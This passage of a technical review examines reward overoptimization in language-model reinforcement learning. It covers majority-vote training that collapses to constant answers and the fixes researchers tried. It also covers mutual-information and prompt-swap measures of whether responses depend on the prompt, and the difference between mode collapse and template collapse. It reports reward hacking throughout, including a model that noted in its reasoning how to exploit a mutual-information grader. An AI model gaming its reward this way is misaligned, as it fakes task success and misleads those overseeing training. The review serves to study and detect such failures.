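The simplest protection is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of the DAPO problems, about 170, with true labels. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on this set as on the competition problems, so a small labelled set was enough to pick a checkpoint close to the best one. Early stopping leaves the reward unchanged and only limits how long the policy can exploit it.

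Fixing the labels before training prevents the policy from changing the answers it is rewarded for matching. The team stored the starting model's majority answer to each problem and used these answers as labels throughout training. A policy that answers "1" to every problem then earns reward only where the stored label is 1. Training was stable, and performance was comparable to the best performance reached with ordinary majority voting.

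Training only on easier problems also helped. The team kept either the third of DAPO on which the starting model did best or the third on which its votes were most concentrated, which can be selected without labels. Accuracy held up through three passes over the subset, or about 1,090 steps, well past the point where training on the full set had collapsed. The reward quickly settled near 0.9, so the policy had little to gain from giving every problem the same answer. The researchers note that collapse could still occur with longer training.

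Zhang and colleagues tried to make agreement harder to fake by having a separate model rewrite each problem in different words without changing its solution. The winning answer on the original problem became the label for the rewritten one, and vice versa. Training was stable on MATH but still collapsed on DAPO. The researchers suggest this was because the rewritten DAPO problems differed less from the originals. By their own scores, rewriting changed the complexity of the vocabulary and sentences less than half as much on DAPO as on MATH, although it changed the richness of the background almost as much. A more basic weakness is that rewriting only makes a constant answer harder to reach. A policy that answers 0 to both versions still earns the full reward.

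Their other method was stable on both datasets. It takes votes from a teacher, a slowly changing copy of the policy whose weights are an average of the policy's weights over time. If the policy starts answering 0 to every prompt, it gets little reward until the teacher does the same. The teacher's labels became more accurate during training, while the accuracy of a fixed teacher's labels barely changed. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on DAPO with the slowly changing teacher scored 80.6% on MATH-500, compared with 78.0% with the fixed teacher and 86.6% with true labels.

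A few true labels can also help, but this may not work reliably. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* trains a model without labels and without relying on a vote. The model's accuracy dropped late in training, but not when a small share of the training used true labels. For the process reward models in the second section, a verifiable reward on a tenth of the problems stabilized training in one study and failed in another.

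Whether the gains last also depends on the starting model. Of the models Rahman and colleagues tested, only those specialized in mathematics kept their gains under majority voting. Llama-3.2-3B did not, but it did better when the team first fine-tuned it on 43,500 mathematics problems with written-out reasoning. Fine-tuning on the same problems without the reasoning did not help.

### Why wrong votes often do little harm

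Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the vote succeeds early on, despite often being wrong, because its mistakes mostly cancel. Each training step adds up the updates from many problems and applies the sum to shared weights. With 64 or more problems in a batch, a problem's own update accounted for less than 1% of the change in the policy's responses to that problem. A wrong label therefore barely affects its own problem, and it does harm only if it pushes in the same direction as other wrong labels.

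They split the majority-vote update into a part along the update that true labels would give and a part at right angles to it. The first part changes only the size of the step. The size of the second part, relative to the true-label update, is R, with

R² = ε · (s_e/s_g)² · (1 + (εB − 1)ρ_e) / (1 + (B − 1)ρ_g).

B is the number of problems in the batch, and ε is the share of them with a wrong winner. For single problems, s_e is the typical size of the errors and s_g is the typical size of the true-label updates. ρ_e measures how much the errors point in the same direction across problems, and ρ_g measures the same for the true-label updates.

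Suppose half the winners are wrong, errors and true-label updates are equally large, and ρ_g is 0.02, close to what Wilson and colleagues measured. If the errors are unrelated (ρ_e = 0), increasing the batch from 256 to 2,560 problems lowers R from 0.29 to 0.10. If the errors share a direction as strongly as the true-label updates do, the same increase lowers R only from 0.54 to 0.50, because a larger batch doesn't average out shared errors.

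On Qwen3-4B-Base, the errors of the majority vote shared no more direction than those of a random reward. Across five models, the expected updates from votes and from true labels pointed the same way, within the precision of the measurement. The team then damaged the true labels on purpose, using responses from a smaller model:

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | Cosine with the true-label update |
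|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, flipped at random | 20.4% | 1.01 |
| True labels, flipped for the longest correct and shortest wrong responses | 20.4% | 0.29 |
| The same rule, with more flips | 31.4% | −0.13 |

A cosine of 1 means the directions are the same, though sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. The two middle rows have equal error rates but very different effects. This agrees with the multiplication experiment, where universality mattered more than the number of errors, but these measurements come from full-size language models.

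The cancellation also helps explain how a policy can learn from votes it gets wrong. The starting model's most common answer was wrong on 66 hard test problems. After 20 steps of training on other problems, the most common answer was correct on 13 of them, nearly three times the rate from resampling alone.

After 20 steps, the most common of 64 answers was right on 77.2% of MATH-500 problems when the model was trained on the vote, still below the 84.5% reached with true labels. The comparison of directions leaves out problems on which every response is right or every response is wrong, which made up 92 of the 256 in the main model's first batch. Including them barely changed the estimated cosine but raised R from 0.43 to 0.75. The omitted problems presumably include some that the policy never solves, where a vote can only reinforce a mistake.

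Wilson and colleagues also found that, at step 20, fixed labels from the starting model were nearly as accurate as current votes but produced only 63% of the useful part of the update, compared with 98% for current votes. So the fixed labels that kept Shafayat and colleagues' training stable may also slow it down.

### When do the errors line up?

When a model gives the same answer to every problem, its errors are about as widely shared as they can be. While the wrong answers that win the vote differ between problems, such as 240 on one and 3/8 on another, their effects on training can cancel. Once many of them are 0, they push the model in the same direction. On this account, the early gains can be followed by collapse, and the change comes when the errors stop being specific to each problem.

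The studies covered different amounts of training. Wilson and colleagues trained for 26 steps of 256 problems, or 6,656 problems. On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The Wilson run, which supports the majority vote, therefore stopped at about the number of problems where accuracy on DAPO began to fall, and after far fewer updates. Wilson and colleagues also mention that entropy rose sharply after step 15 and that they did not analyse what followed.

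They expect trouble when a policy is trained repeatedly on the same problems, because small shared errors can then accumulate. Rahman and colleagues' run fits this, since its policy had gone through the 1,024 problems about 30 times when it collapsed. The DAPO run doesn't fit, because one pass takes nearly 1,090 steps and the policy collapsed before any problem was repeated. Hard problems and small batches may have been enough to cause that collapse. In Wilson and colleagues' models, the shared part of the true-label update starts to outweigh the part specific to each problem at batch sizes of 37 to 66 problems, and the DAPO run used only 16 per step.

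Nobody has measured whether errors share a direction during a run that later collapses. Over nine early steps, Wilson and colleagues saw errors from successive updates add up slightly faster than unrelated errors would, but much more slowly than the true-label updates. Repeating that measurement on DAPO up to step 600 would show whether the errors from wrong votes start to share a direction before accuracy falls or only as it falls.

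## How can dependence on the prompt be measured?

An engineer could have detected the policy that answered 0 to its science questions by counting zeros, but only one who already suspected a constant answer would think to do so. More general measures estimate how well a prompt can be identified from its response, or how similar the responses to different prompts are. The meaning of any of these numbers depends on choosing beforehand which prompts to use, which part of the response to measure, and which baseline to compare against.

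### Choosing the prompts, the level and the baseline

The prompts should call for different outputs. Two hundred arithmetic problems with different answers are a good set for detecting a constant answer. Mixing in translation tasks would partly hide the constant answer.

The set of prompts should also stay the same throughout training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) measured how similar repeated responses to the same prompt were, for 100 prompts, after each of three training stages: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model) and RLVR. The ranking of prompts by similarity barely changed from one stage to the next, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99 across four models. Some prompts get more uniform responses than others, so an engineer who drew new prompts at each checkpoint would confuse differences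 between prompts with the effect of training.

It matters which part of a response is measured, because one part can stop varying with the prompt while another keeps adapting to it. *RAGEN-2*, by Wang and colleagues, supplies the main method below and scores only an agent's written reasoning, not its actions. Wang and colleagues also found runs in which nearly every output had a valid format but the reasoning carried little information about the prompt, so a format check can't replace a measurement of the content.

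The natural baseline is the reference model, sampled on the same prompts with the same settings. Opening 60% of solutions with "First" is unremarkable for a policy if the reference model did so 58% of the time. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) uses a similar baseline, although it measures drift rather than dependence on the prompt. It represents each response by a reward model's internal features, then computes how far the response is from those the policy gave before reinforcement learning. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as reward hacking were much further away than normal ones.

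### Scoring every response under every prompt

Wang and colleagues estimate mutual information by checking whether a response fits its own prompt better than other prompts in the same batch:

1. Take P prompts and sample G responses to each.
2. For the k-th response to prompt x_i, written y_ik, compute its log-likelihood under every prompt x_j in the batch: L(i,k,j) = log π(y_ik|x_j). The policy generates nothing new here. It only assigns probabilities to text that already exists.
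3. Record whether the response's own prompt gives it the highest score.
4. Compare the score under its own prompt with the logarithm of its average probability over all P prompts.

Step 3 gives the retrieval accuracy,

accuracy = (1/PG) · Σ over i, k of 1[ i = argmax over j of L(i,k,j) ],

where 1[…] is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. When responses carry no information about the prompt, accuracy is at chance, 1/P. Step 4 gives the likelihood gap,

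gap = (1/PG) · Σ over i, k of { L(i,k,i) − log[ (1/P) · Σ over j of exp L(i,k,j) ] }.

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits. The procedure reuses the responses already sampled for training and needs no second model. The main runs in *RAGEN-2* used 8 prompts with 16 responses each. Scoring every response against all 8 prompts gives 1,024 scores per batch, 896 of them for mismatched pairs. Chance accuracy is 12.5%.

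Suppose a batch has three prompts, and each response has a log-likelihood of −10 under its own prompt and −16 under each of the other two. The average probability is then (e^−10 + 2e^−16)/3. Its logarithm is −11.09, so the gap is 1.09 nats. The table gives the results for other values.

| Under the true prompt | Under each other prompt | Retrieval accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| −10 | −100 | 100% | 1.10 nats |
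| −10 | −16 | 100% | 1.09 nats |
| −10 | −11 | 100% | 0.55 nats |
| −10 | −10.1 | 100% | 0.07 nats |
| −12 | −12 | 33%, by guessing | 0 nats |

In this example, retrieval accuracy stays perfect as long as the true prompt has any lead, while the gap shrinks with the lead. In a real batch, the lead varies from response to response, so accuracy declines more gradually. Accuracy is easier to interpret because its chance level is known, but a partial loss of dependence can reduce the gap without changing accuracy.

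### Why small batches hide differences

The top two rows of the table are nearly identical, although the log-likelihoods differ enormously, because the gap cannot exceed log P, which is 1.10 nats for three prompts. The average in the formula includes the true prompt, so it is at least 1/P times the response's probability under that prompt. Subtracting the log of this average from the response's log-probability under the true prompt therefore leaves at most log P. In *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019) analysed the same estimator for machine learning in general and noted that it needs a large batch when mutual information is high.

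A precise policy might give responses that identify the exact question among many thousands, while a vague policy's responses reveal only which of 16 equally common topics the question came from. A batch of 8 random prompts gives the precise policy 3.0 bits and the vague one about 2.6 bits on average, a difference that sampling noise could easily hide. With 64 prompts, the figures are 6.0 and about 3.8 bits. A policy could therefore lose most of its sensitivity to the question before a batch of 8 showed much change. A complete collapse is visible at any batch size because the figure drops to zero.

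Poole and colleagues also give an upper estimate, which leaves the true prompt out of the average. In the example with −10 and −16, the upper estimate is 6 nats, so the two estimates only narrow the information to between 1.09 and 6 nats. When every score is −12, both estimates are zero. These bounds hold on average over randomly drawn batches but can fail for a single batch.

An engineer can also compute the likelihoods with a fixed language model instead of the changing policy. Wang and colleagues warn that the result is only a proxy for the exact mutual information. The analysis by Poole and colleagues implies that a poorly matched model lowers the estimate on average and does not raise it above the true value. With a fixed model, any change in the estimate between checkpoints must come from the responses, which is an advantage. But a fixed model may miss differences that only the policy's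 own probabilities would reveal.

A simpler comparison leaves the prompt out entirely. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates mutual information as the entropy of a model's tokens without a prompt, minus their entropy with one. It uses this estimate to study preference data, but the method would be poor at detecting collapse. A policy that answers "1" to every question has almost no entropy when given a prompt, yet it might still write varied text without one. The difference would then be large even though the answers ignore the question. Averaging over real prompts, as Wang and colleagues do, avoids this mistake.

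### An older use against "I don't know"

Researchers used mutual information to reduce generic replies before RLHF was applied to language models. In *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2015) studied chatbots trained to imitate dialogue, including one trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. This model ranked "I don't know." above "My name is Robert." when asked its name, and above "Twenty-five." when asked its age.

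The published scores amount to a small cross-scoring test. The average log-likelihood per word of "I don't know." was −0.86 after "What are you doing?", −0.91 after the question asking for a name and −0.79 after the one asking for an age. These values are so close that the reply carries almost no information about which question was asked.

The team's remedy was to choose the reply T to a message S that maximizes

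log p(T|S) − λ · log p(T).

The second term penalizes replies that are likely regardless of the message. With λ = 1, the expression is the pointwise mutual information of S and T, and its average over messages and replies is the mutual information. The likelihood gap of Wang and colleagues estimates the same average, computing p(T) from the batch. The 2015 team used the formula only to choose replies from a finished model, not for training.

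The penalty also lowered the scores of fluent replies, because ordinary sentences are likely under p(T) too, and some of the chosen replies were ungrammatical. One fix applied the penalty only to the first few words. Another generated a long list of candidates and reranked them with a second model that predicted the message from the reply. On Twitter conversations, reranking raised the number of distinct word pairs per generated word from 0.107 to 0.270. The reranked replies, which depended more on the message, were also somewhat better, as their score for overlap with human replies rose from 4.31 to 5.22.

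These chatbots were trained without a reward. The paper attributes the problem partly to the data, where "I don't know" appeared in 0.45% of the subtitle sentences, a high rate for one phrase. A low score alone therefore doesn't show that a reward is the cause, which is another reason to measure the reference model too.

### Length, copying and similar prompts

Long responses push the gap to its ceiling. Suppose a response has 500 tokens and a wrong prompt lowers each token's log-probability by 0.02 nats on average. The total difference is 10 nats, so with 8 prompts the gap is practically at its ceiling of log 8, or 2.08 nats. This can happen even if most of the response is boilerplate, as long as the rest contains enough detail to identify the question.

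The main versions in *RAGEN-2* divide the gap by the number of tokens, which favors short responses. The ceiling for the 500-token response becomes 0.004 nats per token, while a 50-token response that identifies its prompt equally well scores ten times as high. If training shortens the responses, the per-token gap can rise without any increase in dependence. Wang and colleagues also use a version that divides by the spread of scores within the batch and smooths that spread over time. This makes the curve steadier, but changes in the spread can also move it. The safest approach is to plot the raw gap, the per-token gap and the response length together.

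Copying from the prompt inflates every version of the measure. A policy that restates the question and then answers 0 gets perfect retrieval accuracy. A related experiment suggests that deliberate copying need not become common, even when a model could gain from it. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B with a reward for mutual information between its reasoning and its output. Two of the three training prompts included information about the grader. In rare cases the model tried to exploit this, once noting in its reasoning that a direct match would yield high mutual information. Average mutual information barely differed between the three prompts.

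That result concerns copying the answer into the reasoning, though. Restating the question is a normal way to begin a solution, so a policy can inflate its score without exploiting anything. Some of the one-step responses in the experiments with process reward models only restated an equation from the problem.

Similar prompts in a batch lower the measured dependence. If a batch of 8 consists of four prompts that each appear twice, even a perfect policy's outputs can't be matched to one copy over the other. The gap is then at most log 4, or 2 bits instead of 3, and retrieval accuracy is about 50%. Prompts that differ only in small details cause a smaller drop. The reference model's score on the same batch shows how much of a low value is due to the prompts.

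A high score is also weak evidence of quality. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) tested for dependence in another way, by training a decoder to recover the prompt from the response. On preference pairs about helpfulness, mathematics and safety, the decoder could not distinguish the responses people had chosen from those they had rejected, and its accuracy stayed near 50% however much data it had trained on. This is unsurprising, because a bad answer usually still addresses the question. A reward can therefore be failing even when dependence is high, although low dependence can still be a warning.

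### Finding a constant answer inside a varied response

As the sucrose example showed, one number for the whole response can miss a constant final answer. Measuring dependence token by token might seem to solve this. *MIRL* (2026) does so for models that describe images. For each token y_t in the description, it computes

H(y_t | q, y_<t) − H(y_t | I, q, y_<t),

where I is the image, q is the question and y_<t is the text written so far. The difference shows how much the image reduces uncertainty about the next token, and its average over a passage shows how much that passage depends on the image. The measure can locate a passage that the model could have written without looking.

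It works poorly on final answers, however, because it takes the earlier text as given. Once a model has written out a correct calculation, the answer is predictable from the calculation alone. The problem statement adds almost no further information, so a correct final answer scores near zero, just as an answer that is the same for every prompt does. Cross-scoring only the answer tokens has the same flaw if the calculation stays in the context.

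A better approach is to extract the final answers and compare them across prompts. If one answer accounts for 95% of responses to problems with different solutions, the answers depend little on the prompt, and there is no need to calculate probabilities. To get a number in bits, an engineer can sample several answers to each problem, estimate the entropy of the answers overall, H(A), and their entropy given the problem, H(A|X), and subtract the second from the first. Small samples make this estimate too high. Suppose a policy picks a random number between 1 and 1,000 whatever the problem. With only one sampled answer per problem, each problem appears to have its own fixed answer, so the estimate is high even though the true value is zero. Shuffling the answers among the problems and repeating the calculation shows how large this error is.

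### Similarity, phrase counts and edits

Cross-scoring needs access to a model's probabilities. Other measures need only the text, so they also work on models available only through a company's interface.

One measure of dependence on the prompt compares the average similarity of responses to the same prompt with the average similarity of responses to different prompts. An embedding model turns each response into a vector, and the cosine of the angle between two vectors measures how similar the responses are. If the two averages start at 0.80 and 0.30 and end at 0.85 and 0.84, sharing a prompt no longer makes two responses much more similar.

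*Is Convergence Inevitable?* reports that the same-prompt average for one 7-billion-parameter model rose from 0.790 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.831 after RLVR. Without the different-prompt average, that rise doesn't show whether the model's dependence on the prompt changed. Kirk and colleagues have published scores for both same-prompt and different-prompt diversity in models trained with RLHF, so the comparison has some precedent.

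Embeddings can detect a topic that recurs in different words, such as the stories that all turned into weddings. They are less suited to detecting a constant final answer, because changing one number in a long solution hardly changes the embedding. As in cross-scoring, prompts on similar subjects also make their responses more similar.

The most direct measure is the share of prompts whose responses contain a given phrase or opening. Zhao and colleagues used it to measure the spread of "Thought Process:", and OpenAI used it to track mentions of goblins. Both counted a phrase that someone had already noticed. To look for unknown ones, an engineer can list all the short phrases and openings in the responses, then rank them by how much more common they are than in the reference model's responses. In a long list, some increases will be due to chance, so any finding needs checking on a fresh set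 of prompts.

Phrase counts can detect a habit while it is still too small to change the likelihood gap noticeably. Wang and colleagues prove that if a share α of responses switches to a template that is the same for every prompt, and the rest don't change, mutual information falls to at most 1 − α times its earlier value. If the template is easy to tell apart from the other responses, mutual information falls to exactly 1 − α times that value. Such a template could therefore replace 5% of responses and lower mutual information by only 5%, which sampling noise could hide. The count of a phrase found only in the template would rise from 0 to 5% of responses, which would be obvious.

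Reading a few outputs is an informal way to count phrases, but it often misses the repetition of rare ones. If a phrase appears in a tenth of responses, someone who reads ten has a 26% chance of seeing it at least twice, while someone who reads a hundred is almost certain to. Exact counts miss variants, such as the different reassurances that Anthropic's early models added to their answers.

**Edits to the prompt.** An engineer can also change a detail that should change the answer. Doubling the water in the sucrose problem should double the answer from 68.4 to 136.8 grams, but the collapsed policy would presumably still answer 0. This test detects a constant answer even when the reasoning before it varies. If the correct answer to the edited problem is known, the test also measures accuracy.

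Some answers will change by chance because the policy samples its responses. The test therefore needs a control that paraphrases the prompt without changing the correct answer. Dependence on the prompt is the share of answers that change after a meaningful edit, minus the share that change after a paraphrase.

*Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) shows why the control matters when the measurement uses probabilities. It scored a fixed set of responses under the original prompts, then again after adding an instruction to reason step by step, repeating the prompt, or both. Each edit shifted the models' log-likelihoods in a consistent direction, and making both edits produced roughly the sum of the separate shifts. Neither edit changes the correct answer, so a change in likelihood is not evidence that a model has responded to a change in the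 problem.

Testing models with small edits to their inputs is well established. Wang and colleagues cite two methods from 2020, contrast sets and CheckList, as examples. Neither was designed to track reward overoptimization, and using prompt edits to detect it during reinforcement learning is still a proposal.

### Moving a response to another prompt

All the measures so far describe the policy. To test the reward as well, one can pair a response with an unrelated prompt and score it again. If the response keeps its reward across many unrelated prompts, the policy can earn that reward with output that doesn't depend on the prompt.

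Variants of this test already exist for reward models, including the prompt-swapping test by Mao and colleagues. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, score each response under its own prompt, a generic instruction, wrong prompts and three paraphrases. They report how far the score falls under the wrong prompts, in standard deviations of the original scores. The paraphrases serve the same purpose as the control in the editing test.

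The raw change in score can mislead, because training on preference pairs leaves each prompt free to have its own offset. A moved response can therefore gain or lose reward simply because the new prompt has generally higher or lower scores. In this invented example, the spider question has scores about 3 points higher than the question about Peru:

| Response | Score on the Peru question | Score on the spider question | Lead over ordinary answers, Peru | Lead over ordinary answers, spiders |
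|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answers to that question, on average | 2 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| An answer about Lima | 2.5 | 3 | +0.5 | −2 |
| "Great question!" | 3 | 6 | +1 | +1 |

The answer about Lima fits the spider question much worse than its own, as its lead over ordinary answers shows, even though its score rises by half a point when it is moved there. "Great question!" keeps its whole lead and would beat the ordinary answers to both questions. A simple summary is how often a moved response beats responses written for the new prompt, since offsets cannot affect that number.

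However, offsets partly reflect real differences in response quality between prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used six reward models to select the best 30% of responses from a pool covering many prompts. Subtracting each prompt's average score, estimated from separate responses, lowered the human helpfulness ratings of the selected set by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. Offsets therefore help when choosing data across prompts, but they are irrelevant to whether a response moved to another prompt can beat the answers already there.

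The result also depends on how the prompt is changed. When Xu and colleagues had a reward model rank between 4 and 32 solutions to the same problem, deleting the question preserved the ranking better than any other change they tried, including attaching a different question. A test that only deletes the prompt could therefore make the reward seem independent of the question even when a conflicting question would lower the score. Their main measure, the absolute change in score, doesn't distinguish a rise from a fall, so the direction of the change is also needed to tell whether a response keeps its reward.

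Moving a response to an unrelated prompt is an easy test for a reward model, which can reject the response just for being off topic. *RMGAP* (2026) keeps the topic the same and pairs each of four responses in different styles with a prompt written to suit it. For the question of what armed robbery is, a terse response is paired with a request for a precise legal definition, and a chatty one with a prompt about a workshop for teenagers. A reward that ignored the prompt would favour the same response all four times. Three reward models from the Skywork family averaged between 65% and 70% on this benchmark, so they often failed to change their preference when the prompt called for a different style.

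For a verifier that returns only yes or no, the test measures a wrong answer's universality. The best evidence that universality matters comes from the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues. Before any reinforcement learning, they also measured how strongly the prompts would reinforce one another. For each prompt, they computed the weight change that would make its accepted wrong answer more likely, then compared the directions of these changes. The average cosine between prompts was 0.02 when each wrong answer worked on only one prompt, 0.29 when the same wrong answer worked on all of them, and 0.03 for correct answers. This check needs access to the policy's gradients, and nobody has shown that it predicts collapse in a full-size language model.

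Combining the two kinds of measurement could help explain why a policy repeats itself. If its most common phrase scores higher than ordinary answers on most prompts, the reward is a likely cause. If the phrase scores lower on most prompts, the current reward doesn't explain the repetition, and the cause may be earlier training, the KL penalty or a reward that has since changed. Zhao and colleagues came closest to this combined test when they counted their collapsed policy's most common phrase and then submitted nearly the same phrase to a range of judges.

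## How does this differ from mode collapse?

Strictly, mode collapse means that a model's responses concentrate on a few of the many acceptable ones, though developers often use the term for any repetitive output. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that models asked to name a US state kept answering California or Texas. Both answers are correct, so the models had lost variety but were still doing what the prompt asked. A policy that answers "Thought process:" to every question is no longer doing what the prompt asks.

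### Four combinations

Within-prompt diversity and dependence on the prompt can each be high or low. In this example, the prompts "Name a US state" and "Name a fruit" are equally common, and a policy that varies its response picks one of three responses with equal probability.

| Within-prompt diversity | Dependence on the prompt | Responses about states | Responses about fruit | I(X;Y) | H(Y given X) | Condition |
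|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Ohio, Texas, Utah | Fig, plum, apple | 1 bit | 1.58 bits | Healthy |
| Low | High | California every time | Apple every time | 1 bit | 0 bits | Mode collapse |
| High | Low | "Good question.", "Let me think.", "Happy to help." | The same three | 0 bits | 1.58 bits | Template collapse |
| Low | Low | "Thought process:" every time | "Thought process:" every time | 0 bits | 0 bits | One fixed response |

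Mode collapse removes the conditional entropy, template collapse removes the mutual information, and a single fixed response removes both. The total entropy H(Y) is the sum of the conditional entropy and the mutual information. It is 2.58 bits for the healthy policy and lower for the other three, so a fall in total entropy doesn't show which failure has occurred.

A policy can belong in different rows depending on what an engineer measures. The policy that solved the sucrose problem and then answered 0 belongs in the bottom row only when the engineer measures its final answers.

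Low within-prompt diversity is also not always a fault. A model asked for the capital of Peru should say Lima every time. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) therefore defines mode collapse as responses that are more similar to each other, on average, than the target responses are. By that standard, responses are too similar for some combinations of model and dataset and too varied for others.

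### A correction about text-davinci-002

The idea that RLHF causes mode collapse spread partly through a 2022 forum post about OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked for a random number between 0 and 100, the model strongly favoured 97, while an older model without this fine-tuning spread its choices fairly evenly. When asked "Are bugs real?", it almost always replied that there is no one answer, and it gave nearly the same reply when asked whether AIs are real.

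That reply was nearly prompt-independent for questions of the form "Are these things real?", but not across a wider range of prompts. Other prompts led to other stock responses, and some still produced varied ones. The post's author contrasted this with the stories that all turned into weddings.

The author later added a correction because OpenAI had not used RLHF on text-davinci-002. The company had fine-tuned it on samples that people had rated highly. A reply, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, then examined text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained with RLHF, and did not find the preference for 97. The base model did not consistently have higher entropy than the fine-tuned models across two of the original prompts and two new ones.

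The reply also revisited a story about a chatbot that hires a lawyer. The older davinci model ended the scene with someone leaving in six of the ten continuations listed, though the narrator walking out early had seemed a striking sign of collapse in text-davinci-002. That comparison used a low temperature (a sampling setting that favours likely words), which itself reduces variety.

The reply is not strong evidence that RLHF preserves diversity either. It covers only a few prompts and acknowledges that overoptimized policies have lower entropy. It also uses uncertainty about the next word as its measure, which a commenter thought could miss the problem. A story can have many plausible next words at every point and still always end at a wedding. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* separately measures next-word variety and variety between whole outputs,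 and finds that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect them differently.

The same commenter complained that text-davinci-003 kept writing rhyming poems after he had told it not to rhyme. If this anecdote is accurate, the format of the poems no longer depended on an instruction that should have changed it, which is a different problem from a loss of variety.

The correction makes mode collapse much weaker evidence of an overoptimized reward. The best-known example came from a model that was not trained with reinforcement learning against a reward model, so near-identical responses to one prompt can't show that such training went too far. Human ratings could still have contributed to the collapse, because OpenAI used them to choose the fine-tuning samples, which is a mild form of optimization.

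### What RLHF did to the two kinds of diversity

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made the first careful measurement of both kinds a year later, in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first by supervised fine-tuning and then by RLHF with β = 0.05. They repeated the experiment with five sizes of OPT, an older model family.

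They sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Per-input diversity is the variety among the 16 summaries of one post, averaged over posts. Across-input diversity is the variety among 500 summaries, one from each post. They scored both with three measures: the number of distinct word sequences, corrected for length; one minus the average cosine similarity of the summaries' embeddings; and how often sentences contradicted rather than implied one another.

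With LLaMA, RLHF greatly reduced per-input diversity on the first two measures and reduced across-input diversity only slightly. The third measure showed no meaningful difference. The paper gives exact scores for OPT, including these for the smallest and largest models:

| Model and measure | Per-input, before and after RLHF | Across-input, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| 125 million parameters, word sequences | 0.81, 0.15 | 0.86, 0.69 |
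| 125 million parameters, embeddings | 0.50, 0.15 | 0.73, 0.63 |
| 6.7 billion parameters, word sequences | 0.79, 0.07 | 0.87, 0.87 |
| 6.7 billion parameters, embeddings | 0.45, 0.06 | 0.73, 0.73 |

In the largest model, RLHF caused mode collapse in the strict sense, nearly eliminating the variety among summaries of the same post while leaving the variety between summaries of different posts unchanged.

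Kirk and colleagues describe the small drop in LLaMA's across-input diversity as the first rigorous demonstration of "across-input mode collapse", meaning a bias towards one style whatever the input. The drop may well reflect a shared style, but across-input diversity corresponds to total variety, which can also fall just because the responses to each prompt have become more uniform.

Comparing the two embedding scores better shows how much the summaries depend on the prompt. In the 6.7-billion-parameter model, summaries of different posts differed more than summaries of the same post by 0.28 before RLHF and by 0.67 afterwards. In the smallest model, where across-input diversity clearly fell, this gap still widened from 0.23 to 0.48. By this measure, the summaries depended more on the post after RLHF.

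The loss of variety also came with better summaries. GPT-4, as the judge, preferred LLaMA's RLHF summaries to its supervised ones, and a separate reward model also scored the RLHF summaries higher for the largest OPT model. The paper doesn't show where quality peaked during training, so some overoptimization is possible. Still, an engineer who rejected the RLHF policy because per-input diversity fell would have rejected an improved policy.

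When the team raised the KL penalty coefficient β from 0.01 to 1, per-input diversity fell further and performance generally got worse. This is surprising, because a larger penalty should pull the policy back towards the more varied supervised model.

The experiment was narrow. The team found no meaningful differences in diversity on general instructions, possibly because their measures suit short outputs. The models are also small and old by 2026 standards.

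### The same metaphor from different companies

Newer models show a similar split between the two kinds of diversity. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or a product description. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's responses to the same request exceeded 0.8. They studied more than 70 models and reported 25 in detail.

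Different models also gave similar responses, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Two Qwen models produced the same motto word for word. Asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

The models were still responding to the request, and the river appeared because the prompt asked about time. When Jiang and colleagues paired responses at random from the whole collection, the similarity was only between 0.1 and 0.2.

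In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. They asked for metaphors on 12 topics and found that responses from the same model to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.805, close to the original result. They also compared responses to different prompts, using responses from 43 of the original study's models. Similarity was 0.111 between responses from the same model and 0.109 between responses from different models.

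If each model repeated a large stock of content whatever the prompt, its responses to different prompts should resemble each other more than they resemble other models' responses. Going by those last two figures, they hardly did. But a stock phrase that appears in a small share of responses could change such an average too little to be noticed, and the goblins probably would too.

Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute how much the models have collapsed. Responses to the same prompt share a topic, length and tone, so they look similar even when their ideas differ. Pairs that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20–32% of them scored above 0.8. The original same-prompt pairs scored above 0.8 about two to three times as often, so the shared topic, length and tone don't explain all of the similarity.

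There is also no reliable human comparison. The river appeared in 80.5% of the newer models' time metaphors, but it is also one of the oldest human metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human responses but discarded them because they suspected language models had written most of them.

Similar outputs from different companies' models are weak evidence about any one reward. A quirk in one company's reward model would not explain why its competitors' models also use the river. Shared training data could explain it, as could models learning from each other's outputs, and Jiang and colleagues mention both. But reward models can share shortcuts too, such as favoring lists, so agreement between models doesn't rule out a fault in their rewards.

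### Collapse without a faulty reward model

Raters who prefer familiar text can cause mode collapse even if the reward model learns their preferences perfectly. Zhang and colleagues write the reward, apart from a noise term, as

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α · log π_ref(y|x).

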